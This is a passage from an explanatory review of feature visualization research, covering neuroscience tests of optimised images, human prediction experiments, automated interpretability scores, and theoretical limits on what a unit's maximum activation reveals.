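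Neuroscientists published a test of this kind in 2019, on the primary visual cortex of five mice. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each, while a microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons. Overnight, the researchers trained convolutional networks on the responses and ran a regularized ascent from random noise for 150 neurons per mouse. They averaged the gradients of four networks trained from different random starts, which should make the images depend less on the quirks of any one network. Over the next few days, they showed the images to the mice and recorded the same neurons.

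Textbooks describe neurons in this area as responding best to striped patches that fade at the edges. The optimised images instead contained sharp corners, curved strokes and checkerboards, which might look like an artifact in an artificial network. In one mouse, however, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their optimised image than to the best striped patch, and the difference was statistically significant for 93. Only two responded significantly more to the striped patch.

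The researchers also searched 5,000 new photographs for the patch that the network predicted would activate each neuron most. These patches closely resembled the optimised images, although 114 of the 150 neurons responded more to the optimised image. This preference was significant for 52 neurons, while 11 responded significantly more to the photograph patch. The resemblance is good evidence that the optimised images reflected what the neurons respond to in natural scenes. But the researchers had picked neurons that responded reliably and that the network predicted well, so the method would probably do worse on an average neuron.

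Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, did a similar experiment in monkeys, targeting V4, a visual area further along the path the brain uses to recognise objects. Their images pushed the activity of chosen V4 sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also used images to control whole populations of sites, with more independence between sites than anyone had achieved before, although they say the method is not yet perfect.

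Real neurons respond to some synthetic images more strongly than they ever do in natural conditions. So if an optimised image activates an artificial unit more than any photograph does, that alone doesn't prove the image is exploiting a flaw in the network.

Other neuroscientists have searched without a predictive network. They showed a monkey pictures from a generator of the kind Nguyen's team had used on artificial units. They ranked the generator's input codes by the neuron's responses to the pictures, then selected, recombined and mutated the codes to make the next set. The search therefore can't exploit a predictive network, though the generator still limits what it can find.

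### Twenty images per neuron

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) also tested the diversity approach on real neurons in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. For each neuron, they made 20 images that differed as much as possible in their pixels. Each image had to produce at least 85% of the response to the neuron's best image, as estimated by the predictive network. This minimum prevents the problem with channel 143, where an image might differ from the others only because it activates the unit less.

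Ding and colleagues first tested the method on simulated neurons whose behaviour they knew. The method produced nearly identical images for neurons that responded to stripes only in one exact position. It produced images with shifted stripes for neurons that responded wherever the light and dark bands fell. The variation in the images therefore matched the neurons' known behaviour.

They then showed the images to 500 real neurons in eight mice. On average, a neuron's response to its set of 20 diverse images was 75% of its response to its best image, somewhat below the predicted 85%. Random changes to the best image that altered the pixels by the same amount produced much weaker responses, so the strong responses to the diverse images were not simply due to the changes being small.

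Ding and colleagues searched more than 41 million crops of natural images, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20 crops that reached the 85% level in the network. The crops that did reach it closely resembled the synthetic images but varied less. In this case, optimisation showed more of what the neurons respond to than photographs did, and the images it produced still looked natural.

Many of the neurons had a two-part receptive field. One part needed a fixed, coarse pattern, while the other responded to a fine texture even when the texture moved. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help to find the boundaries of objects. InceptionV1 has somewhat similar units, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that these units often respond at object boundaries, but also where the level of detail changes without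 any boundary. The mouse neurons could also respond to such changes.

### A model of the brain without the brain

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, by Bladon and Bent (May 2026), applies gradient ascent to a model of the human brain but does not test the resulting images on people. TRIBE v2 predicts brain-scan signals at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of a video network. Bladon and Bent optimised grey still images for seven brain regions, with five random starts for each. They used no learned prior, which could itself have added faces to the images. They maximised the predicted response of the chosen region minus the average for the rest of the cortex, because maximising the region's response alone tended to raise the responses of many regions together.

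| Region | Known preference | What the optimised images showed | Predicted response of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small edges | Dense fields of small edges and swirls | 0.155 |
| V2 | Contours and textures | Much the same, with a few more junctions | 0.138 |
| V3 | Contours and textures over larger areas | Similar patterns at a larger scale | 0.179 |
| V4 | Curves, parts of shapes and colour | Organised curves, two to three times the scale of V1's patterns | 0.292 |
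| MT | Motion | Radial or diagonal streaks | 0.490 |
| FFA | Faces | Eyes, noses and jaw outlines | 0.339 |
| PPA | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 |

The match with known neuroscience is encouraging, especially for MT. The still images for MT looked like frozen motion, perhaps because the video network had learned to recognise signs of movement in still frames. But Bladon and Bent knew what to expect from each region before they looked. The PPA images show why this matters, since their straight lines would fit buildings but few people would guess "scenes" from them. Bladon and Bent decline to interpret them that far.

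Some of the images were also not specific to their region. The V3 image produced a higher predicted response in V4 (0.251) than in V3, and the V2 image produced a higher one in V1 (0.158) than in V2. These neighbouring areas have overlapping preferences, which may explain the results as much as any fault in the images does.

The clearest sign of adversarial structure was in the face region. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the image gained a fine pink and teal texture, which they regard as adversarial, on top of a recognisable face. The predicted response barely changed, from 0.339 to 0.343, so the change in the image could not be detected from the response alone. They also disclose that they replaced one of the face images in their main figure with the clearest face the method had produced. Facial features appeared in all five runs, but the figure makes the typical result look better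 than it was.

The comparison with natural faces used one photograph and one drawing, so the optimised image's fourfold advantage over the photograph is only a rough estimate. Because the study included no brain scans of people looking at the images, it can show what TRIBE v2 has learned, but not whether the face region itself would respond.

### When photographs and visualizations disagree

In May 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied diffusion-model features whose visualizations can be compared with dataset images. Some visualizations showed roses or waterfall foam, which also appeared in the images that activated those features. Another visualization suggested that its feature responded to a diagonal layout, which people would probably have missed from the dataset images alone because they were so varied.

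The content could also have come from the generated pictures that the ascents started from. This is unlikely for the diagonal feature, because those pictures showed no consistent diagonals.

Raw channels were harder to interpret. One produced butterfly shapes at one stage of the diffusion process and noise that changed with the random seed at two others. Another produced the jumble of fur, eyes and paws, the supposed adversarial maximum. The dataset images that activated it all showed animals, including dogs, cats and bears, so guessing "animals" from the jumble would have been correct.

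A feature can also give a clear picture at one stage of the diffusion process and an empty one at another. Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualized each feature at up to three stages, choosing those where it was most often among the strongest. One feature produced human figures at two stages, and its dataset images also contained them. At the third stage, the ascent reached an activation of only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at its highest, and produced a plain image much like the starting picture. The highest activation came at the stage where the feature was least often among the strongest in normal use, so choosing the image with the highest activation would have favoured that stage.

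## Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

A visualization can help people guess a unit's responses correctly even if it resembles nothing in a photograph. Researchers test how often this happens by showing people visualizations and asking them to predict the unit's responses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures an explanation's usefulness as the share of predictions people get right with it minus the share they get right without it. The subtraction matters because people can often guess well without knowing anything about the unit.

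### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues were the first to run such a test on units inside a network rather than on its final output. They used channels of InceptionV1 and made the synthetic images with the recipe from *Feature Visualization*, including its diversity term. A trial went as follows:

1. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activate a channel. The other side showed nine that push its activation as low as possible. The references were either all synthetic or all photographs.
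2. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the channel's range of activations over 50,000 ImageNet photographs.
3. The participant chose the photograph that seemed more likely to activate the channel strongly, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen showed the right answer.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks each judged 45 channels. They chose correctly 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they chose correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic references, and more often very confident.

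The 82% is good evidence against the most pessimistic view of feature visualization. If the images had contained only patterns that exploit the network, participants should have done no better than with no references. But participants didn't need to understand a channel to choose correctly, since a shared colour or texture could be enough. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph.

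The second experiment had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and used 80 channels. Lay people did about as well as experts. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, they were right 65 ± 5% of the time with a synthetic image and 73 ± 4% with a photograph. Adding more references, or references for low activations, tended to help, especially when the references were photographs.

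Published visualizations often show hand-picked units, so Borowski's team compared channels chosen for their clear visualizations with random ones. The hand-picked channels were only slightly easier to predict. The team also considered whether the synthetic images were too extreme, since they activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Stopping the ascent at the photographs' activation level didn't solve this, because the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

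Photographs were not better for every channel. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic references and nine with photographs, while for another it was the other way round. Ten answers per channel is too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that researchers should look at both kinds of image when they can.

### Causes and correlates

The advantage of photographs was surprising because of an old argument for optimisation, which researchers usually trace to *Feature Visualization*. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually show dogs' faces too, but if a unit responds only to the eyes, gradient ascent should not add a face. An optimised image should therefore separate the causes of the activation from things that merely accompany them.

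Asking people to choose between two ordinary photographs is a poor test of this claim, because they can choose correctly by knowing only something that tends to appear alongside the feature the unit detects. For example, someone who mistakes an eye detector for a face detector will still pick the photograph of a dog's face. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore asked people to predict how changing a photograph would affect a unit's response.

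Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, each with a plain square hiding part of the picture. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. If the channel responds to eyes, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

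Five groups of 50 people did this online. Those who saw synthetic images as references were right 67 ± 4% of the time, compared with 60 ± 3% for those who saw no references. The other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. They saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

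People probably reached 60% without references because channels often respond to a photograph's main object. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have scored 63%. People who saw the visualizations did only about four points better than this rule, which ignores the channel.

Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the original task online with 260 people, using some of the same channels. The table compares the experiments in which participants saw a full set of references.

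| Experiment | Synthetic | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first laboratory experiment | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | Near 50% |
| Two photographs, second laboratory experiment | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | Not tested |
| Two photographs, online | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% | Not tested |
| Two copies with hidden parts, online | 67 ± 4% | 66–67% | 60 ± 3% |

The advantage of photographs in the original task held up well, but the 82% figure for synthetic images did not, although the later experiments used different sets of channels and participants. By the survey's measure, the usefulness of the visualizations was roughly 30 points in the first experiment but only 7 in the test with hidden parts.

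These results are evidence against the causal claim in the form that matters most to researchers, that people learn more about causes from optimised images than from photographs. They are weaker evidence on whether the optimised images contain the information at all. The square's sides were 40% as long as the photograph's, so it hid about a sixth of the picture. A square that size will often cover both a dog's eyes and much of its face, so the test may rarely have required the fine distinctions that optimisation is supposed to reveal. The test also included only 18 channels, and the margins of error are wide enough that optimised images could have an advantage of a few points.

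People did no better with blurred photographs than with ordinary ones, even though blurring removed much of the misleading context and directed them to the important patch. This suggests that correlates were not the main difficulty. Some channels may respond to things that people find hard to recognise in any kind of reference.

Better visualizations can help with this task, however. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar test with 174 people and three networks, including a vision transformer. People who saw images from MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, did significantly better than people who saw images from the older recipe. Participants saw one of two versions of MACO, the older visualizations, or nothing, so the test can't show whether MACO is better than photographs. (The smaller study by Görgün and colleagues, in which VITAL did better than MACO, also used partly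 hidden photographs.)

### Larger and newer networks

Most of this evidence comes from InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because with more units, fewer features have to share each one. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people did the original task with two photographs, and about 30 of them judged each unit.

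With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs seemed slightly harder. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network where the researchers tested both, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. However, that network's visualizations were more useful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

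Researchers had tuned the visualization recipe mainly for InceptionV1, which could easily have made this comparison unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted the recipe automatically for each unit. They ran the ascent until it had largely settled, and used the strongest diversity term that still left the synthetic images at least as activating as any photograph. They didn't make synthetic images for the vision transformers because they could not find a method they trusted. The available one added so much random noise to the image that they considered it close to a random search.

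Participants also rated how confident they were in their answers. Confident answers were more often right for almost all the networks when participants saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic images. A researcher who finds a visualization convincing may therefore have little reason to trust that feeling.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on images paired with text. Previously, people had chosen between photographs from the very ends of each unit's range. Now the photographs came from slightly further in, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but people who had seen synthetic images did barely better than chance, and people who had seen photographs also did much worse than before.

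This may be the most damaging result for prediction, because people can learn little about what a unit usually does from a picture that is useful only for a tiny fraction of photographs. Zimmermann's team considered whether the harder test was unfair because a unit might respond to different things at different levels. They argued against this, pointing out that the units' activations formed a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster at the top. But a single peak doesn't rule it out. A unit that responds to both cats and cars could also have one if the two produce similar ranges of activation.

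The result doesn't hold for every unit, either. The visualizations of InceptionV1's curve detectors were informative at activations well below the maximum, though those units are a favourable case.

### Choosing by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues reported a flaw in the task. A participant can pick the photograph that activates the unit just by noticing that the other one looks like the references for low activation.

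To measure the effect, they repeated the task for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range. These contain little information about what the unit responds to, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the original experiment, they had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Those scores are 23 and about 26 points above the new baselines, which reverses the order of the two networks, so small differences between networks in this task mean very little.

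Elimination can't fully explain why photographs helped more than synthetic images, because photographs also helped more in the part of Borowski's second experiment where people saw only strongly activating references. But elimination does make high scores less impressive. Borowski's team measured activations before the network replaced negative values with zero, so someone who recognised a strongly negative photograph was often using a distinction that the next layer never receives.

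Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In one, people clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a single new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis included 377 people.

The researchers scaled scores on the clicking task so that 50 meant chance and 100 was the maximum. The median was 86 for a transformer trained to classify labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four newer models of about the same size, including DINOv2 and DINOv3. As with the older visualizations, people's confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy. They were most confident when they described DINOv2's features, although that network had the lowest clicking score and its descriptions agreed least from person to person.

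The new tasks remove the shortcut, but they don't isolate the effect of feature visualization. Every participant saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and heatmaps marking the feature in them, so someone could have ignored the synthetic image and done just as well.

### Replacing the participants

Experiments with people are too expensive to cover a whole network. The 2023 study estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

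Let *q*⁺ be the photograph that activates the unit strongly and *q*⁻ the one that activates it weakly. *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are the matching sets of references, and *s*(*q*, *E*) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\left(\alpha\left[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\right]\right).$$

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 when the bracket is zero. The researchers fitted the constant *α* to people's scores on 5% of the units from the 2023 study. They call the average of *p* over 20 trials the Machine Interpretability Score.

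Suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to its own references and 0.3 to the others, while the weakly activating photograph has similarities of 0.45 to its own references and 0.35 to the others. The bracket is then 0.4. If *α* were 5, the probability would be 0.88.

The score matched people's results closely. The correlation was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units, where the researchers estimate that noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. They also picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks from units that nobody had tested. In a new experiment with 236 people, the high-scoring units were easiest and the low-scoring ones hardest, as the score had predicted.

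They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. Networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to score lower. In a preliminary test, directions found by sparse autoencoders scored no better overall than a network's original units.

Most of these results come from using photographs as references, because photographs had worked best with people. The researchers also applied the score to feature visualizations in a supplementary analysis, but the large survey of networks doesn't show how informative visualizations are.

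The formula can also give a probability above chance through elimination alone. In the example, suppose the strongly activating references were useless, so that both photographs had a similarity of 0.4 to them. The bracket would still be 0.15, because the weakly activating photograph resembles the weakly activating references, and the probability would be 0.68. The formula may match human scores closely partly because people also choose by elimination.

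A high score doesn't show that a unit does anything useful, either. When Zimmermann and colleagues followed one network through its training, the score was above chance before training began. It peaked after the first pass through the data and then fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect that units early in training respond to simple things such as colours, which people recognise easily. The score measures whether a unit's extreme photographs look alike, and they can look alike even if the unit's weights are random, for example if it responds most strongly to blue.

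Other automatic measures try to separate different aspects of interpretability. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes one measure of how clearly a set of images shares a common theme and another of whether the set contains several themes. It also compares its measures with people's judgements.

### How far the results reach

Some would say the original task was biased towards photographs, because the references and the photographs people chose between came from the same source. Someone could match two pictures of birds without knowing what about a bird activates the unit. Borowski's team reply that the purpose of an explanation is to predict how a network behaves on natural inputs, and that photographs did this better than synthetic images. This is a fair answer if the goal is prediction, because a researcher who wants to know which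 photographs activate a unit can look at other photographs and need not give synthetic images an equal chance.

These experiments provide weaker evidence about inputs unlike those in the dataset. Feature visualization isn't limited to arrangements that occur in photographs, which its defenders see as an advantage. But the experiments all tested predictions about photographs, some partly hidden, so they can't show whether visualizations help people predict a unit's response to drawings, scans or images from a new camera.

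The comparisons between synthetic images and photographs also covered few methods and networks. Most used the 2017 recipe, and all used convolutional networks rather than vision transformers, which are now among the most widely used vision networks. MACO and VITAL have done better than older methods in tests with hidden parts, but those tests compared visualizations with one another, not with photographs. Guided diffusion, which produces the most realistic images, has so far been used only in easier tests, in which people described what its images had in common.

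Even good predictions would not show that the network processes synthetic pictures and photographs through the same units, because participants see only images, not the activity of intermediate units. If an engineer rerouted a synthetic picture through different units, without changing the picture or the network's responses to photographs, the participants' scores would stay the same.

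## Testing how the network processes the image, and what a maximum can prove

To find out whether the network processes a visualization in an unusual way, researchers have to look at the activity of the units between the input and the visualized unit. Geirhos and colleagues recorded that activity for visualizations and photographs and found surprisingly little in common. They also proved that a unit's maximum, even if computed perfectly, guarantees almost nothing about how the unit responds to other images.

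### Comparing activations layer by layer

The check uses output units, such as the one for "airplane", because the training labels define what these units should respond to, while hidden channels have no labels. A good "cat" visualization, for instance, should activate units that respond to paws, as photographs of cats do.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1:

1. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualizations of each with the 2017 recipe.
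2. They ran these and ordinary photographs through the network, leaving out photographs that it misclassified, and recorded the activations in its 138 layers and sub-layers.
3. In each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations of two images at a time. They did this for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a visualization and a photograph of its class.
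4. They averaged the results over the classes.

A rank correlation compares the order of two lists and ignores the sizes of the numbers. This is useful here because visualizations often produce much higher activations than photographs do. Sort the *n* units of a layer from most to least active for each image, and let *d*ᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of unit *i*. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

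$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

It is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is a made-up layer with five units:

| Unit responds to | Cat photograph A | Cat photograph B | "Cat" visualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| Ears | 5 | 12 | 90 |
| Whiskers | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Sofas | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| Wheels | 0 | 1 | 30 |

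Photograph B produces much stronger activations than photograph A, but only ears and whiskers swap places in the order. The squared rank differences therefore add up to 2, and the rank correlation is 0.9. For the visualization and photograph A, the squared differences add up to 22 and the correlation is −0.1.

Raw correlations vary a lot from layer to layer, so the researchers put them on a common scale:

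$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The three quantities are the average correlations between a visualization and a photograph of its class, between photographs of different classes, and between photographs of the same class. A score of 1 means that a visualization is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and a score of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of another class are.

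The similarity score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, a "cat" visualization was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas or airplanes would be. The similarity score rose in the last third, but some rise was expected because the ascent increases the class score and the last layers are closest to it. Geirhos and colleagues caution that higher similarity in these layers doesn't mean that the activation came through the same path in the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same overall result.

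They accept that a good visualization could differ from photographs in low-level details such as edges, but argue that it should match photographs in the middle and later layers, where units respond to more complex things such as parts of objects. They conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed only because they looked unlike the training data. The researchers therefore recalculated the two reference levels with photographs from two other collections: ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes but on which standard classifiers are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate, and NINCO, which contains only objects from outside the ImageNet classes. If unfamiliarity alone disrupted the processing, the network should also have processed two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object very differently.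 Instead, its processing of the two was much more similar than its processing of visualizations and photographs, except in the last few layers.

This rules out ordinary unfamiliarity, but NINCO consists of photographs, and the researchers acknowledge that visualizations may be much further from the training data. Simple drawings of cats, or cats cut out and pasted onto grey, would be a useful extra control. If these also scored near 0, a low score would be weaker evidence about feature visualization in particular.

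### What a low score means

The conclusion is broader than the experiment, which covered ten classes, one network and one recipe. Researchers who study circuits mostly visualize hidden units, and the experiment included none. The tests in which people predicted responses well above chance also used hidden units, and Borowski and colleagues found good performance across a broad range of layers. The result for output units may not apply to a curve detector in an early layer, which has only a few layers below it in which an image could take an unusual route.

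Photographs of a class also tend to share backgrounds. Cats often appear indoors and birds near grass, and Görgün and colleagues used relevance weighting to suppress this kind of background. Shared backgrounds make two photographs of a class more similar to each other, which puts a visualization without a background at a disadvantage in the comparison.

Photographs also tend to share a layout, because photographers usually put the subject near the middle, while an optimised image often repeats a pattern all over. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 activations, from 64 channels at 12,544 positions. The correlation compares them position by position, so fur in a corner doesn't match fur in the centre.

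More fundamentally, the check penalises optimisation for separating causes from correlates, which is its purpose. If optimisation succeeds, the picture should lack some of what photographs contain, and the network should process it somewhat differently. Geirhos and colleagues give an example in which every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass the check but mislead the viewer about the unit. A picture of bare grass would explain the unit better, yet it could well score lower.

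They therefore present the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualization. The grass example casts some doubt on whether it is necessary, at least if passing means getting close to 1.

The check also does not measure how much each activation affects the "cat" score. Many units in a layer have little influence on that score, but every unit counts equally in the correlation. A visualization might match photographs on the few units that matter and differ on all the others, or the reverse. One could weight each activation by its contribution to the score, as VITAL does for hidden units. A better test would be to switch off the units through which photographs raise the "cat" score and see whether the visualization also stops raising it.

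Where the two reference levels are close together, small differences in correlation also produce large changes on the scale. Suppose photographs of the same class correlate at 0.32 and photographs of different classes at 0.30. A visualization at 0.30 then scores 0 and one at 0.32 scores 1. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers in which the levels were less than 0.01 apart, and smoothed the curve over neighbouring layers. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which compares activations layer by layer to evaluate a different family of explanation methods, reports a related problem in ResNet50, where the values in the early layers were so tightly clustered that they could hide differences between methods.

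All this explains why a good visualization might score below 1, but a score near 0 over so many layers is harder to explain. By the time the network is detecting textures and parts, a picture with cat fur and cat ears, even repeated and without a background, ought to have more in common with cats than a pizza does. So the result is fairly strong evidence that these particular images activate the middle of InceptionV1 in an unnatural way, and that researchers can't use them to infer the steps it takes to recognise a cat. It is much weaker evidence about whether the images show the right features, and it doesn't settle whether a picture of a hidden unit is misleading.

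### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) took up the check and tried to pass it. Its method starts the ascent from a photograph *x*₀ instead of noise, and climbs

$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda \lVert h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0)) \rVert.$$

Here *h* is the list of activations in an early layer, and *τ* is a random crop with added noise, applied identically to both images. The penalty keeps the early activations close to those of the photograph. With a suitable *λ*, the ascent exaggerates details already in the photograph, such as the markings on a bird.

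The researchers took 1,751 photographs from 50 classes, all correctly classified by InceptionV1, and used the method to raise the score of each photograph's own class. They measured how strongly each altered photograph correlated with the other photographs of its class. Ordinary visualizations again did badly on this measure. The accentuated photographs correlated with the others more strongly than unaltered photographs of the class did with one another, and the researchers call them "super-natural".

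An image can correlate more strongly with the photographs in a class than they do with each other. Suppose half of the variation in each photograph's activations comes from what the class has in common, and the other half from content particular to that photograph. Two photographs of the class would then have a correlation of 0.5. An image with only the common part would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with each of them. If photographs of different classes had a correlation of 0, the image would score 1.41 on the scale of Geirhos and colleagues.

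They describe the similarity between two photographs of a class as the most a good visualization could reach, but an ideal summary of the class could exceed it, which makes scores near 0 look worse. An image can also exceed it for the wrong reason, because what the photographs have in common includes the grass as well as the bird.

Accentuated photographs have an advantage because they start with a natural background and layout, and because the penalty directly favours natural activations in one layer. Without the penalty, the images drifted towards something like ordinary visualizations, so the starting point wasn't enough by itself. A very strong penalty kept the match close in the early layers but made it worse in the later ones. The experiment shows that an image can raise a class score while the network processes it much like a photograph, but it doesn't show that this is true of images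 that start from noise.

Even when the network processes an image naturally, a viewer can misread what the image means. "School bus" was one of the classes that a photograph of an iguana suppressed most. Yet the photograph changed a lot when the researchers accentuated it towards "school bus", and a viewer might conclude that the network had seen something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore suggest hiding any part of the image that did not contribute to the original activation. They also tested people's predictions on deliberately untypical photographs. People were right 58% of the time with accentuated photographs, 56% with dataset examples and 50% with no explanation.

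VITAL comes close to optimising for the check, since it matches the activations of photographs in several layers. Görgün and colleagues did not run the check, but they plotted the activations of ResNet50's last hidden layer for five dog breeds on a two-dimensional map. The photographs formed five clusters. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the correct clusters, while the images from ordinary Fourier ascent collapsed onto a single point away from all the photographs. Such maps distort distances, but the collapse suggests that the late rise in similarity on InceptionV1 may not occur in every network.

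DeepInversion's images also fell in the right clusters, although it was hard to recognise a dog in them. So an image can produce activations close to those of photographs without resembling a photograph.

### Two units with the same maximum

Suppose gradient ascent always found the highest activation that any image could produce in a unit. Geirhos and colleagues asked what this would reveal about the unit's response to other images.

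The simplest case is an image with one pixel, whose brightness *x* runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One unit computes

$$f(x) = x.$$

Another hardly responds until the pixel is almost white:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 0.01x & \text{if } x \le 0.99 \\ 0.0099 + 99.01(x - 0.99) & \text{if } x > 0.99. \end{cases}$$

Both units have their minimum of 0 at black and their maximum of 1 at white, so their visualizations are identical. But at *x* = 0.9, a light grey, *f* gives 0.9 and *g* gives only 0.009. Someone who expects light grey to activate a unit strongly because its visualization is white will be right about *f* but far off about *g*.

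The theory generalises this. The observer sees the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with the two activation values, together written Φ(*f*). A *decoder* *D* is any rule, such as a computer program or a person's way of reading pictures, that uses Φ(*f*) to predict the activation for every possible image. Its error is the largest difference between the predicted and true activations over all images.

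Proposition 1 describes a decoder that ignores the pictures and always predicts the value halfway between the minimum and maximum activation. Since every activation lies between these two, the prediction is never off by more than half the range. For *f* and *g*, the decoder always predicts 0.5 and is never off by more than 0.5.

Theorem 1 shows that for many kinds of function no decoder can promise more than this. Take any decoder and any function *f* of the given kind. There is always another function *f*′ of the same kind with Φ(*f*′) = Φ(*f*) and

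$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \right| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

A decoder receives the same information about two functions with the same extremes, so it has to make the same prediction for both. If their true values at an image differ, the prediction is wrong by at least half the difference for one of them. At *x* = 0.9, *f* and *g* differ by 0.891, so the decoder is off by at least 0.4455 on one of them. At the bend, they differ by 0.9801, so the error is at least 0.49.

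To get an error of exactly one half, the paper uses a different pair of functions. The first stays at 0 until *x* = 0.5 and then climbs to 1, while the second climbs to 1 by *x* = 0.5 and stays there, so at *x* = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Because these functions reach their extremes over whole stretches, the proof works only if the visualization picks the same points for both. The pair *f* and *g* doesn't need this assumption, and a bend closer to white, with a flatter stretch before it, brings the error arbitrarily close to one half.

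Theorem 2 concerns the easier task of saying only whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Here too, for every decoder and every non-constant function, there is another function with the same extremes for which the decoder is wrong about some image. The right answers for *f* and *g* differ everywhere between *x* = 0.5 and about 0.995, nearly half of all possible inputs.

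### Which functions a maximum pins down

An observer who knows something about the function in advance might do better. Geirhos and colleagues worked through a series of assumptions, most of which turn out not to help:

| What the observer knows about the function | Exact activation? | Activation within a chosen error? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
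| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimises the average loss on some data | No | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate *L* | No | No | Only for small *L* |
| It consists of flat or sloping straight pieces | No | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No | No |
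| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that for nearly every function of that kind, there is another function that has the same visualization but that the decoder predicts badly. Prediction can still succeed in some cases. For convex functions, the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter.

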